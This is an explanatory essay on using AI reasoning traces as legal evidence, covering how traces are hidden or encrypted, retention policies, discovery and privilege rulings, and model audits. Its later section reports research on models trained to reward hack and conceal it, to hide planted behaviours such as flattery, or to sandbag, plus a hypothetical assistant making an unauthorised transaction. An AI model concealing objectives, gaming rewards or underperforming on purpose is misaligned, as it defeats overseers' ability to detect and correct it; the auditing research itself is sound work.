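# AI Reasoning as Legal Evidence and the Access It Would Require

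## What an AI system's reasoning consists of and who holds the records

AI reasoning becomes legal evidence when someone in a lawsuit, audit or official inquiry uses the text an AI system wrote while reaching a decision, or the numbers inside the model, to establish why the system acted as it did. Companies now let AI systems screen loan applications, advise customers and operate other software, and a person harmed by the outcome usually wants to know the reason for it. If a human loan officer had made the decision, a lawyer could ask for the file and question the officer under oath. An AI system also leaves records, but what they contain and where they are kept depend on how engineers set the system up and whose computers it runs on.

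### From tokens to tool calls

The systems at issue run on large language models, which are programs that continue a text. Software first splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of many layers, where it combines them with its weights. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The intermediate results are called activations, and the model computes new ones for every token. The last layer produces a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. In the simplest setting, a token with score z gets the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens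 takes two hundred such rounds, and no step in this process records why a token was chosen.

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write at length before answering. This text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model generates the trace and the answer in the same way, one token at a time, and because each new token depends on the text before it, the trace becomes part of the input to the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for business customers of the company's Claude models, describes how the model typically restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops those that fail. The trace can be much longer than the answer. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. A trace may still omit the factors that produced the answer.

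An agent is a model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a database search or a payment system. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and the values to send. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, often after more reasoning. Anthropic treats the whole sequence as a single turn, however many tool calls it contains, and requires customers to send the earlier reasoning back unaltered with each tool result so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

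### A refused loan and its four records

Suppose a lender uses an agent built on a developer's hosted model to handle loan applications. The agent formats an application into the fields the lender's systems require, retrieves a credit file, writes a short note on the applicant and sends the assembled file to a scoring tool. The score falls below the lender's cut-off, so the agent refuses the loan, and the applicant hires a lawyer.

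The lender is most likely to have the transcript, the full record of the run. A good transcript would show her the lender's instructions to the agent, the application before and after formatting, the credit file returned, the note, the values sent to the scoring tool, and the score. She could catch many problems without knowing how models work, such as an income in the wrong field, a stranger's credit file, or a note that mentions something the lender may not lawfully consider.

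How much of this record exists depends on choices the lender's engineers made long before the dispute. *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial from ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on electronic evidence, lists these choices in a model essay. A log may record only that the agent called a tool, or also what the agent sent and what came back. It may cover every request or one in a hundred. It may keep the prompt or only a hash of it, a short fingerprint from which nobody can read the text, and it may or may not name the model version. The mock cross-examination printed after the essay undercuts much of its larger claim, that such a log is the first draft of its operator's defence, but not its list of choices. If the lender logged only that the agent called the scoring tool, the lawyer could not check the figures behind the score. The tool's supplier might have them, since data that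 an agent sends to an outside service falls under that service's own retention policy, as OpenAI warns its customers.

A complete transcript would also contain the reasoning trace, the raw text that the model generated before each step. The lawyer might read there that the model treated a gap in employment as a warning sign before it wrote the note. With a hosted model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the lender ordinarily cannot give her that text, because the developer never sent it in readable form. In a guide written around GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens, though it reports their number and bills for them. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw text, and on several recent models a request to write out the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a service that returns only the final output by default and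 a summary of the reasoning on request. Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, returned its full thinking and that the Claude 4 models replaced it with summaries.

The customer can get an encrypted copy of the reasoning but cannot read it. Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning into a field called a signature, OpenAI supplies encrypted reasoning items on request, and Google attaches an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning state to each thought step. The customer's software sends these blocks back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts its blocks to rebuild the original text. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his machine. He found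 a 600-character signature and no text.

So the lender may hold a copy of the trace that it cannot read, while the developer holds the key and perhaps no copy. If the lender discards the encrypted blocks as useless, it may destroy the last copy of the trace. Even if it keeps them, it would need the developer's help to read them. Anthropic's guide describes decryption only as a step in continuing a conversation, so a lawyer who wanted a trace decrypted for a lawsuit would be asking for something the guide doesn't cover.

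By contrast, a lender that runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could keep every record discussed here on its own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host its open-weight model through one common interface to return the raw trace unless the request excludes it.

The version of the reasoning that developers do release is a summary written by a second system. Anthropic uses a different model for this, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas. But a summary might reduce a long discussion of a particular gap in employment to a statement that the model weighed the applicant's history, and the lawyer could not compare it with the trace. OpenAI and Google send a summary only to customers who ask for one, and Anthropic's newer models omit it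 by default, so a lender whose engineers never changed the setting has an empty summary field in its log.

Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, telling the person watching what they have found and what they will do next. When a customer has summaries switched on, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as summarised reasoning, and Anthropic states that the two are not distinguishable. The lawyer could therefore mistake a progress update for reasoning. The note on the applicant in the loan file, by contrast, is a product of the agent's work and appears in full in the transcript whether or not anyone can read the reasoning behind it.

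Finally, she would learn nothing from the internals without an expert. They consist of the weights, which for a hosted model remain with the developer and any cloud company that runs it, and the activations from the run, most of which are discarded almost immediately. To save computation, servers cache one kind of activation, the key/value tensors for text the model has already processed. OpenAI may keep these in encrypted form for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the equivalent stays in memory for the life of the cache and is then promptly deleted. Both would be gone by the time an applicant read the refusal letter a week later. An expert could recompute the activations by running the same weights over the same tokens, but only if the developer still has that version of the model and somebody kept the exact input, including the raw trace.

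### How long the copies last

Prompts and outputs are kept longer than activations, but usually only for weeks. The periods below apply to business customers who use a model through its developer's own programming interface, which lets one company's software call another's. The figures for Google combine Google's *Data logging and sharing*, which covers logs that customers control, with its *Abuse monitoring*, which covers logs that Google keeps to detect violations.

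| Developer | Default | What lasts longer | What customers can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; at least 30 days for responses stored through its main interface | Saved conversations and agent state, until deletion | Approved customers can have zero retention on eligible services |
| Anthropic | No prompts or outputs, except 30 days for its "Covered Models" | Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts, until deletion; flagged sessions, up to 2 years | Zero retention by agreement, with Covered Models generally excluded |
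| Google | 55 days in abuse-monitoring logs; up to 55 days in the customer's own logs | Logs that the customer saves to a dataset, with no set limit | The customer's own logs, to as little as 7 days or to nothing |

These policies cover prompts, responses and outputs. The lawyer would have to ask the developer whether a given log also contains the raw trace.

Who holds the records can depend on how the lender buys the model. If the lender uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, the retained data stays with Amazon. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days on models it designates "Advanced AI", but the separate logging feature for customers is off by default.

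Developers are also moving some of the copies to their customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system that sends it only a narrow safety signal. The prompts and responses stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under keys that the customer controls. Anthropic defended its 30-day rule as essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but its *Covered Models* now announces an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Such changes determine which company the applicant's lawyer should pursue for the records.

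### The legal routes to the records

In an American lawsuit, she would begin with discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant material. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers documents in a party's possession, custody or control, and Rule 26(b)(1) requires proportionality, meaning that the value of the material to the case must justify the burden of producing it. The transcript on the lender's servers is easy to request. Logs on the developer's servers are harder because the parties can dispute whether the lender "controls" them, a point ComplexDiscovery lists among its propositions for debate.

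If the lender does not control the records, the lawyer can use a subpoena, a court-backed command that requires a company outside the lawsuit to produce documents or testimony. When Google announced in 2024 that it would log paid customers' prompts and responses for 55 days, partly for "required legal or regulatory disclosures", the programmer Simon Willison took the phrase to mean that somebody could subpoena those logs. The timing of a demand may matter more than the right to make it. OpenAI removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, so a demand that arrives on day 40 may come too late if OpenAI had no earlier duty to preserve them.

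A court can address the objection that material is secret by issuing a protective order, which gives the other side access but limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. For instance, the order might restrict a developer's raw traces to the lawyers and one outside expert.

Audits and regulatory inspections can also provide access to records without a lawsuit. In an audit, somebody other than the people who run a system checks it against a stated standard, usually across many decisions at once. The audit's value depends on the records available to the auditor. For government agencies, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a standing dossier on each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A lender with a similar file could at least tell an applicant which version of the model it used to refuse her application. Regulators get their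 inspection power from statutes, which let officials demand records or examine a company's systems within set limits.

People who accept all of this still disagree about which record is worth the effort. Some think courts should read the written reasoning as they would any other business record. Others think investigators need to inspect the model itself, since the text may not reflect the computation behind it. A third group thinks the reasoning is irrelevant and a court should judge the system by its conduct alone.

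## The case for treating reasoning traces as ordinary evidence

A lawyer can demand a human loan officer's notes without first proving that they give the officer's real motives. Such notes can be incomplete, self-serving or wrong, but lawyers still use them together with the rest of the file. Those who regard a reasoning trace as ordinary evidence would treat it the same way. A company's system produced the text in the course of business, somebody stored it, and a court can decide later how much weight to give it.

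In December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced broadly similar guidance for prosecutors on assessing companies that develop or use AI. According to Robinson (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche directed them to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around its AI, and of what the system itself did. Blanche created no new duty to keep records, but he named zero data retention, under which a developer stores no prompts or outputs, as an example of a choice that prosecutors should test for reasonableness.

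In a civil lawsuit, the argument starts from the rules on discovery. A stored trace is electronically stored information, the category in Rule 34 that also covers emails and databases. Each side can obtain it if it is relevant, proportionate and not privileged. It need not be admissible at trial, so a dispute over hearsay can be resolved later. Only people and organisations can hold a privilege, not models, so a company that wants to withhold a trace as privileged has to claim a privilege of its own.

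No ruling described below applies this argument to an actual trace or orders anyone to produce a model's raw reasoning. The rulings concern what users typed and what models returned, so the argument for traces rests on an analogy that is closer on some points than on others.

### What a trace could help to prove

The most obvious use is to establish why a decision was made. Suppose the lender's refusal letter cites low income, but most of the trace is about a gap in the applicant's employment. Her lawyer could use the mismatch to challenge the stated reason, and if the gap was maternity leave, she might have the beginnings of a discrimination claim. A trace about income alone would help the lender instead. In both cases, the trace's value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports the factors that actually produced the refusal.

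A trace can help show whether the system followed its instructions, even if it is a poor guide to what caused the output. The lender may have told the agent to ignore employment gaps. If the trace repeats that instruction and then discusses the gap at length, the lawyer knows that the instruction reached the model and that the model's text departed from it. The lender could use the same passage to blame the developer. Blanche's guidance makes such evidence more important for companies, because he told prosecutors that an instruction to "follow the law" does not by itself show that a company's controls are effective.

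A trace could also bear on notice, meaning whether a defendant knew of a danger. If a user described the symptoms of an overdose to a chatbot, and the trace identified them as an emergency but the answer told the user to get some rest, a lawyer for the user's family would want to argue that the developer had been warned. But notice ordinarily concerns what people in an organisation knew, and a trace that no employee read does not show that any employee knew of the danger. The argument would be stronger if monitoring software had sent the conversation to a human reviewer.

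Foreseeability is easier to argue from many traces than from one. If hundreds of earlier traces contained the same warning before the same bad advice, the family's lawyer could argue that a company with those records should have expected the harm. In criminal cases, under the Justice Department's guidance, unexpected behaviour by a system is not enough to create liability, and prosecutors must still show that responsible people took part with the mental state the offence requires. Wilful blindness meets that requirement for some offences, so unread traces might matter if somebody had deliberately avoided looking at them.

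### Relevance and burden

The largest order for AI records so far came in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which combines 16 lawsuits by news organisations and authors in a federal court in New York. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes the dispute. The news organisations asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026.

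OpenAI had argued that conversations containing none of the plaintiffs' work were irrelevant. Wang disagreed because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original works in the market. Ordinary conversations could show such competition even if they copied nothing. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three protections adequate: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and the protective order already in force. He also distinguished a case about wiretapped phone calls because ChatGPT's users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

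The applicant's lawyer could use the order's reasoning on relevance. If the lender says that its agent treats every employment gap alike, traces from other applications are relevant to that defence, just as unrelated chats were relevant to fair use. Her request would face the same objection about other people's privacy, and she could offer the same protections. But the order gives her only limited support, because OpenAI was a defendant and had already preserved the logs, which consisted of prompts and responses.

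Two months before her order against OpenAI, Wang declined to compel the New York Times, one of the plaintiffs, to produce records from its internal AI tools. She found the records irrelevant to the copyright issues and the request disproportionate. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, the newspaper had argued that reviewing about 80,000 entries would take more than 1,300 hours, or about a minute per entry, which is a modest estimate. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) attributes part of the burden to checking the entries for privileged material, and observes that quantifying the burden has persuaded courts.

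Traces would make such estimates larger, since the reasoning can be several times as long as the answer. If an applicant demanded every trace from every loan application, the lender could make the argument that succeeded for the Times, but it would struggle to argue that producing the trace behind one refusal is a burden, since one person could read it in minutes. A loan agent's routine work would also contain little privileged material for the lender to search for. Courts weighing proportionality must also consider each side's relative access to the information, which favours an applicant who has none.

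So the lawyer would do best to start with her client's own trace and ask for a sample of others only if that trace raised a question a sample could answer. This would not satisfy someone who wanted to prove a pattern of discrimination from the start. According to Arnold & Porter, system-wide logs typically fall outside discovery unless they bear directly on the claims and are within the company's control.

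### Privilege belongs to the people involved

Courts have disagreed about whether one side can read the other's conversations with a chatbot, but their decisions depend on the person who used the chatbot, so the disagreement does not undermine the claim that traces have no special protection. The two protections at issue are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

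In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant received a grand jury subpoena and then used Anthropic's Claude to generate material about possible defences. Judge Jed Rakoff held in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the material. Haynes Boone's *Generative AI in Litigation* (2026) summarises his reasons: the model was not a lawyer, the platform's privacy terms meant the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality, and his lawyers had not directed the work or put their strategy into it.

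In June, a New York state trial court reached the opposite result in *Assini v. Hayward*. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI, which was not a party, for the prompts, uploads and outputs that a defendant without a lawyer had used to prepare his case. He compared his use of the tool to making notes on a legal pad. The court quashed the subpoena, holding that a person who represents himself can claim protection for such preparation, and that using a commercial AI service does not by itself waive that protection. Lewis Brisbois' *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026) notes that the court followed a federal decision from Colorado, which had found it reasonable to expect some privacy when using these tools even though a company stores the messages.

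The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them in a federal criminal case, while the defendant in *Assini* was doing his own legal work in a civil one. These differences do not fully explain why courts disagree, though. A day before *Assini*, a Texas judge protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman who was not representing himself, because the Texas rule covers material prepared by a party as well as by counsel. The judge still made the businessman's side disclose the case documents it had shared with ChatGPT. And in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan on the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a magistrate judge rejected the argument that typing into ChatGPT waives protection, on the grounds that such programs are "tools, not persons".

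None of these courts treated the model as the holder of a protection. As Arnold & Porter (2026) put it in a later review, generative AI "neither confers protection nor automatically destroys it". Protection for a reasoning trace should therefore depend on why someone was using the model. If a lawyer asks a model to find weaknesses in her case, the trace will probably repeat her strategy, and she would have a strong claim to withhold it. The loan agent's trace, by contrast, comes from a business decision made before anyone expected a lawsuit. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) warns that the analysis "changes entirely" when people use AI outputs for business decisions.

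The lender could have both kinds of trace about the same refusal if its lawyers later asked another agent to investigate what went wrong. The traces from the investigation might qualify as work product, but those from the original decision would not become protected just because a lawyer had looked at them. Even the investigation's traces might have to be disclosed, since a court can order the lender to produce ordinary work product if the other side shows substantial need and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship.

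Companies can also settle the matter by agreement. In November 2026, a federal court in Connecticut approved terms in *Air-Evac v. Aetna* that treat prompts, outputs, logs, model settings and "similar materials" created for the case as work product. That wording could easily include a reasoning trace. But Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) stresses that the order was unopposed and establishes no general AI privilege. The order also leaves intact the disclosures that expert witnesses must make.

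### The prompts behind an expert's report

The court in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* has come closer than any other in these cases to ordering disclosure of how an AI system reached a result. The foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven and hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, as an expert witness. Her research assistant ran Shell's documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o to find those that might be relevant. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve", and Shell asked for the prompts.

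Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish granted the request in May 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* reproduces his reasoning. An expert's methodology is open to discovery, and Oreskes's methodology included the process she used to cut Shell's production down to a working set. The foundation pointed to an agreement that protected expert "notes, drafts, or communications", but Farrish did not think it clearly covered prompts. The foundation also said that Oreskes had used only "search terms" and that it had already produced them. Farrish had reason to doubt this, because her assistant's declaration referred to "prompts".

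The foundation objected, and District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order while he considered the objection. The foundation argued, among other points, that Farrish should have applied the narrower rule on what experts must disclose, and that Shell had never served a formal request. Shell replied that AI is not entitled to "special, unwritten discovery rules", according to *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts* (Kim, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq while the objection was pending, called the precedent for the order thin and worried about broad demands for every discarded draft of a prompt.

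Oliver sided with Shell in November. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he overruled every objection and gave a second, independent ground for the order. Under Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i), an expert's report must contain the basis for her opinions, and Oliver held that the prompts used to choose her documents are part of that basis. An expert must therefore disclose them with the report, even if the other side doesn't ask for them. He gave the foundation until 18 December 2026 to comply. It may not be able to comply in full, since it had told Shell that nobody stored the experimental prompts.

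This should encourage supporters of reading traces. Oliver and Farrish both treated the steps leading to a result as discoverable, and neither required Shell to show first that the prompts would explain the model's selection. If an expert must disclose the instructions she gave a model, it seems odd to exempt a record of how the model applied them to each document.

Extending the ruling raises two problems, though. The first is that an expert chooses to put her opinions before the court, and the other side needs her methods to test them. A lender that used an agent to refuse a loan has made no such choice, so the lawyer would have to rely on the general rule about relevance. The second problem concerns experts' own traces. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that experts must disclose the "facts or data considered" in forming their opinions, and that courts read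 the phrase broadly enough to cover AI prompts, uploads and responses. But an expert who uses a hosted reasoning model never sees the raw trace, so it is hard to say that she considered it. Oliver's ground might still cover the trace, because it could be part of the basis for a selection even if she never read it. Shell had no occasion to raise the point, because GPT-4o does not produce a separate reasoning trace.

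Prompts alone can be damaging. In a Texas lawsuit over a fatal factory explosion, an engineer retained by 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The plaintiffs' lawyers used the episode against him at trial, and the jury assigned 3M 30 per cent of the fault in a $61.5 million verdict. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) points out that no court had compelled him to hand over the history. His own instruction hurt him, and a jury could understand it without knowing how the model worked.

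### Whom to serve when the lender has only a summary

All of this helps the applicant only if her lawyer can find someone who has the trace and must produce it. She has sued the lender, which has no readable copy, and the developer is not a party.

She would begin with a Rule 34 request to the lender, which should name the raw reasoning, the summaries and any encrypted reasoning blocks separately. A vague request can lead to disputes over wording, as when the foundation tried to distinguish "search terms" from "prompts". The subpoena in *Assini* covered prompts, inputs, uploads and "corresponding outputs", which would have left room to argue that a trace was none of these. She should also ask for the lender's contract with the developer, the model version, the retention settings and the ID numbers of the requests to the model, because she will need them to find the right log.

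The lender will probably answer that it has only the summary. Farrish's order states the usual rule that a good-faith statement that material does not exist, or is outside a party's possession, custody or control, normally ends the matter unless the other side has solid evidence for doubting it. A bill for reasoning tokens would show that the model had generated a trace, but not that the lender had ever received one it could read.

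She could then argue that the lender controls the developer's copy. Some federal courts require a legal right to obtain the document from whoever holds it, while others accept a practical ability to get it. Under either test, if the contract entitles the lender to its logs on request, the court can order the lender to ask for them. If the developer withholds raw reasoning from all its customers, the lender has a good argument under both tests that it doesn't control at least the trace itself.

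The applicant's remaining option is to subpoena documents from the developer under Rule 45, after giving notice to the lender. If the developer objects in writing, she would have to ask a court to compel production, ordinarily in the district where the developer must comply. For a company based in San Francisco, that court is likely to be in California, wherever the applicant lives. The judge must protect a company outside the lawsuit from significant expense, and may limit or quash a subpoena that demands trade secrets. Communications privacy law may add another obstacle if the trace repeats a user's messages. *Assini* offers little guidance here because the court quashed that subpoena to protect a litigant's preparation for his own case, and a lender's routine decision raises no such concern.

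The problem is harder if the developer has deleted its logs and the only surviving copy is the encrypted one on the lender's servers. Rule 34 extends to data that can be obtained "after translation by the responding party into a reasonably usable form", which would help if one company had both the encrypted text and the key. The lawyer could ask the court to have the lender send the blocks to the developer and to order the developer to decrypt them. The developer would reply that a subpoena requires it to produce its own records, not to perform the service of decrypting someone else's. Neither *Assini* nor the Shell case addresses this. A cooperative lender could simplify matters by asking the developer, as a customer, to decrypt the blocks, and might do so if it expected the trace to show that the developer was at fault.

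If the lender bought the model through a cloud company that keeps the logs, she would have to serve that company as well. One company might then have the log while another has the means to read the reasoning in it.

She could avoid much of this by also suing the developer, because she could then use Rule 34 against it directly, as the newspapers did against OpenAI. But she would need a legal claim against the developer, and couldn't sue it just to see its records. This is simpler for someone harmed by a developer's own chatbot, because the natural defendant is the company that holds the records.

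In a federal lawsuit, the lawyer generally cannot begin discovery, even from companies outside the suit, until the parties have met to plan it under Rule 26(f). That meeting can come more than a month after the lender receives the complaint, and by then the developer may have deleted its logs. To serve the subpoena earlier, she would have to ask the judge for permission, and she may not yet know which developer's model the lender used.

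## The case for inspecting the model itself

Some specialists would say that the applicant's lawyer would not have the reason for the refusal even if she obtained the raw trace. In their view, the trace is another output that needs explaining, and an examiner who wants to know why the system acted has to look at the computation that produced it.

Different computations can produce the same answers. Two lending models might refuse the same hundred test applicants, one because their income is unstable and the other because it infers from an employment gap that an applicant has had a child. Only the second is likely to be unlawful, but a court cannot tell from those hundred results which model the lender used. Some other application would distinguish them, but the examiner has to think of it, and there are far too many possible applications to try them all. A company that knows what the examiner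 will ask can also adjust its model to pass.

The usual reference for this position is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024). They say that auditing a system only by querying it is like evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code. An auditor limited to queries cannot study the system's parts separately, so she might blame the model for a refusal that came from a filter in front of it. They also warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

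Google took the opposite position in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is also only about performance, and a lender could prove that its agent predicts defaults accurately without showing why the agent refused a particular applicant.

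### What each grade of access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish three grades of access to a model. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model. They also describe outside-the-box access, which is information about how the developer built and tested the system. The table applies these categories to the refused loan. Gradients are numbers that show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output.

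| What the examiner gets | Grade | What she could try to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Black-box | Whether removing the employment gap changes the result |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Whether the gap makes a refusal more likely, even if the result stays the same |
| Some activations | Grey-box | Whether the model registers something the application never stated, such as the applicant's sex |
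| Weights, all activations and gradients | White-box | Which details affect the answer most, and what happens when she alters a component |
| Permission to fine-tune (train the model further) | White-box | Whether the model has knowledge or abilities that it does not ordinarily show |
| Training data, source code, documents and internal test results | Outside-the-box | Where a tendency came from and what the developer knew about it |

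Even seeing a model's output probabilities, rather than only its answers, can save an examiner a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a one-word risk rating without reasoning first, and the probability of "high" is 60 per cent with the employment gap and 52 per cent without it. An examiner who saw only the ratings would need roughly six hundred runs of each version to detect that difference reliably, but with the probabilities she would need only one run of each.

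Black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, with each grade including the one before it, but outside-the-box access is separate. A developer could hand over every weight without disclosing the training data, or produce the training records and withhold the model. The records alone may be more useful to a lawyer than the weights alone, because documents can show what people at the company knew, and she can read them without running anything.

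*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies the grades of access to an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs, prompts and tool calls, so it can check whether somebody corrupted the documents the assistant consulted. Only the developer can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator that sees only inputs and outputs has to study a surrogate model built to imitate the original, and can report its conclusions only with low confidence.

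Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position grey-box, although the firm cannot see inside the model. Casper and colleagues would call its access to the model black-box. A lawyer who receives a "grey-box audit" from the other side should therefore ask exactly what the auditor saw.

Outside examiners can rarely do more than query a model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties' grey- and white-box access remains highly limited, and even black-box access depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations, but it cites Casper and colleagues for the reason, so it adds little independent support. It also acknowledges that access to activations and gradients increases the risk that an examiner could reconstruct parts of the model.

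### Finding an objective that somebody planted

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to engage in reward hacking, which means pursuing high scores from the training process instead of doing what its developers wanted, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model through its programming interface did not.

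The result supports the case for deeper access, though only one team worked without it. It gives less support to the claim that examiners need the model's internals, because the teams that succeeded had the training data as well as the weights, and the result doesn't show whether the weights were necessary. That would matter in a lawsuit, since training data is a more familiar object of discovery than weights.

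The organisers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective themselves, which isn't possible with a real loan refusal. But planting it also limits what the exercise can prove about real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training. Even a correct finding would establish only a tendency, so a lawyer who proved that a model pursues high scores would still have to connect that tendency to the refusal of a particular loan.

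*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with results less favourable to white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent replaced the human examiners. It questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

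With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format. The white-box tools did worse. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

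Supporters of inspection can fairly reply that this tested one agent as much as it tested the tools. In one case, a white-box tool found features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Not every outsider can use the winning black-box tool either, because it requires control over the raw text that enters the model, which a developer can withhold from customers. A lawsuit also begins with a suspicion to check, while the agent had to come up with its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues consider harder.

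In other ways, the benchmark was easier for the examiner than a court case would be. A judge would not let an expert offer ten possible reasons for a refusal and take credit if one was right. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour to find, so the scores don't measure how often an examiner would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless decoys in a similar game about models that hide their abilities, and examiners wrongly accused decoys even with access to the models' internals.

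### Two courts and one DNA program

American courts have already had to decide whether people can inspect secret programs that produced evidence against them. The best-developed line of cases concerns TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that analyses mixed DNA samples and estimates how strongly they point to a particular person. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) contrasts two rulings on requests for TrueAllele's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote.

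In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, decided in 2015, a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code. The defendant wanted it to challenge the program's reliability, but the court thought his expert already understood the method, which patents and published articles described. The court also relied on studies that had tested the program. Most of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who developed the program, had a financial interest in it, and testified for the prosecution.

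A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. It observed that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and that all the studies the state cited predated the version of TrueAllele used in the case. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence inspect the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes and facing an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order.

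The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a DNA program that used a similar method. Independent auditors had examined FST's code and found that it silently excluded some of the less informative locations in a sample. The exclusion was not in the program's documentation, and it overstated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors could find the flaw only because a federal judge had ordered disclosure of the code in an earlier case.

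### Source code and weights as evidence

The flaw in FST was an instruction that a person had written and another person could read. A language model has source code too, but most of it is instructions for multiplying the inputs by the weights, and it could be identical for a model that penalises employment gaps and one that ignores them. The difference would lie in the weights, which nobody wrote, so an examiner cannot find a rule about employment gaps by reading through them.

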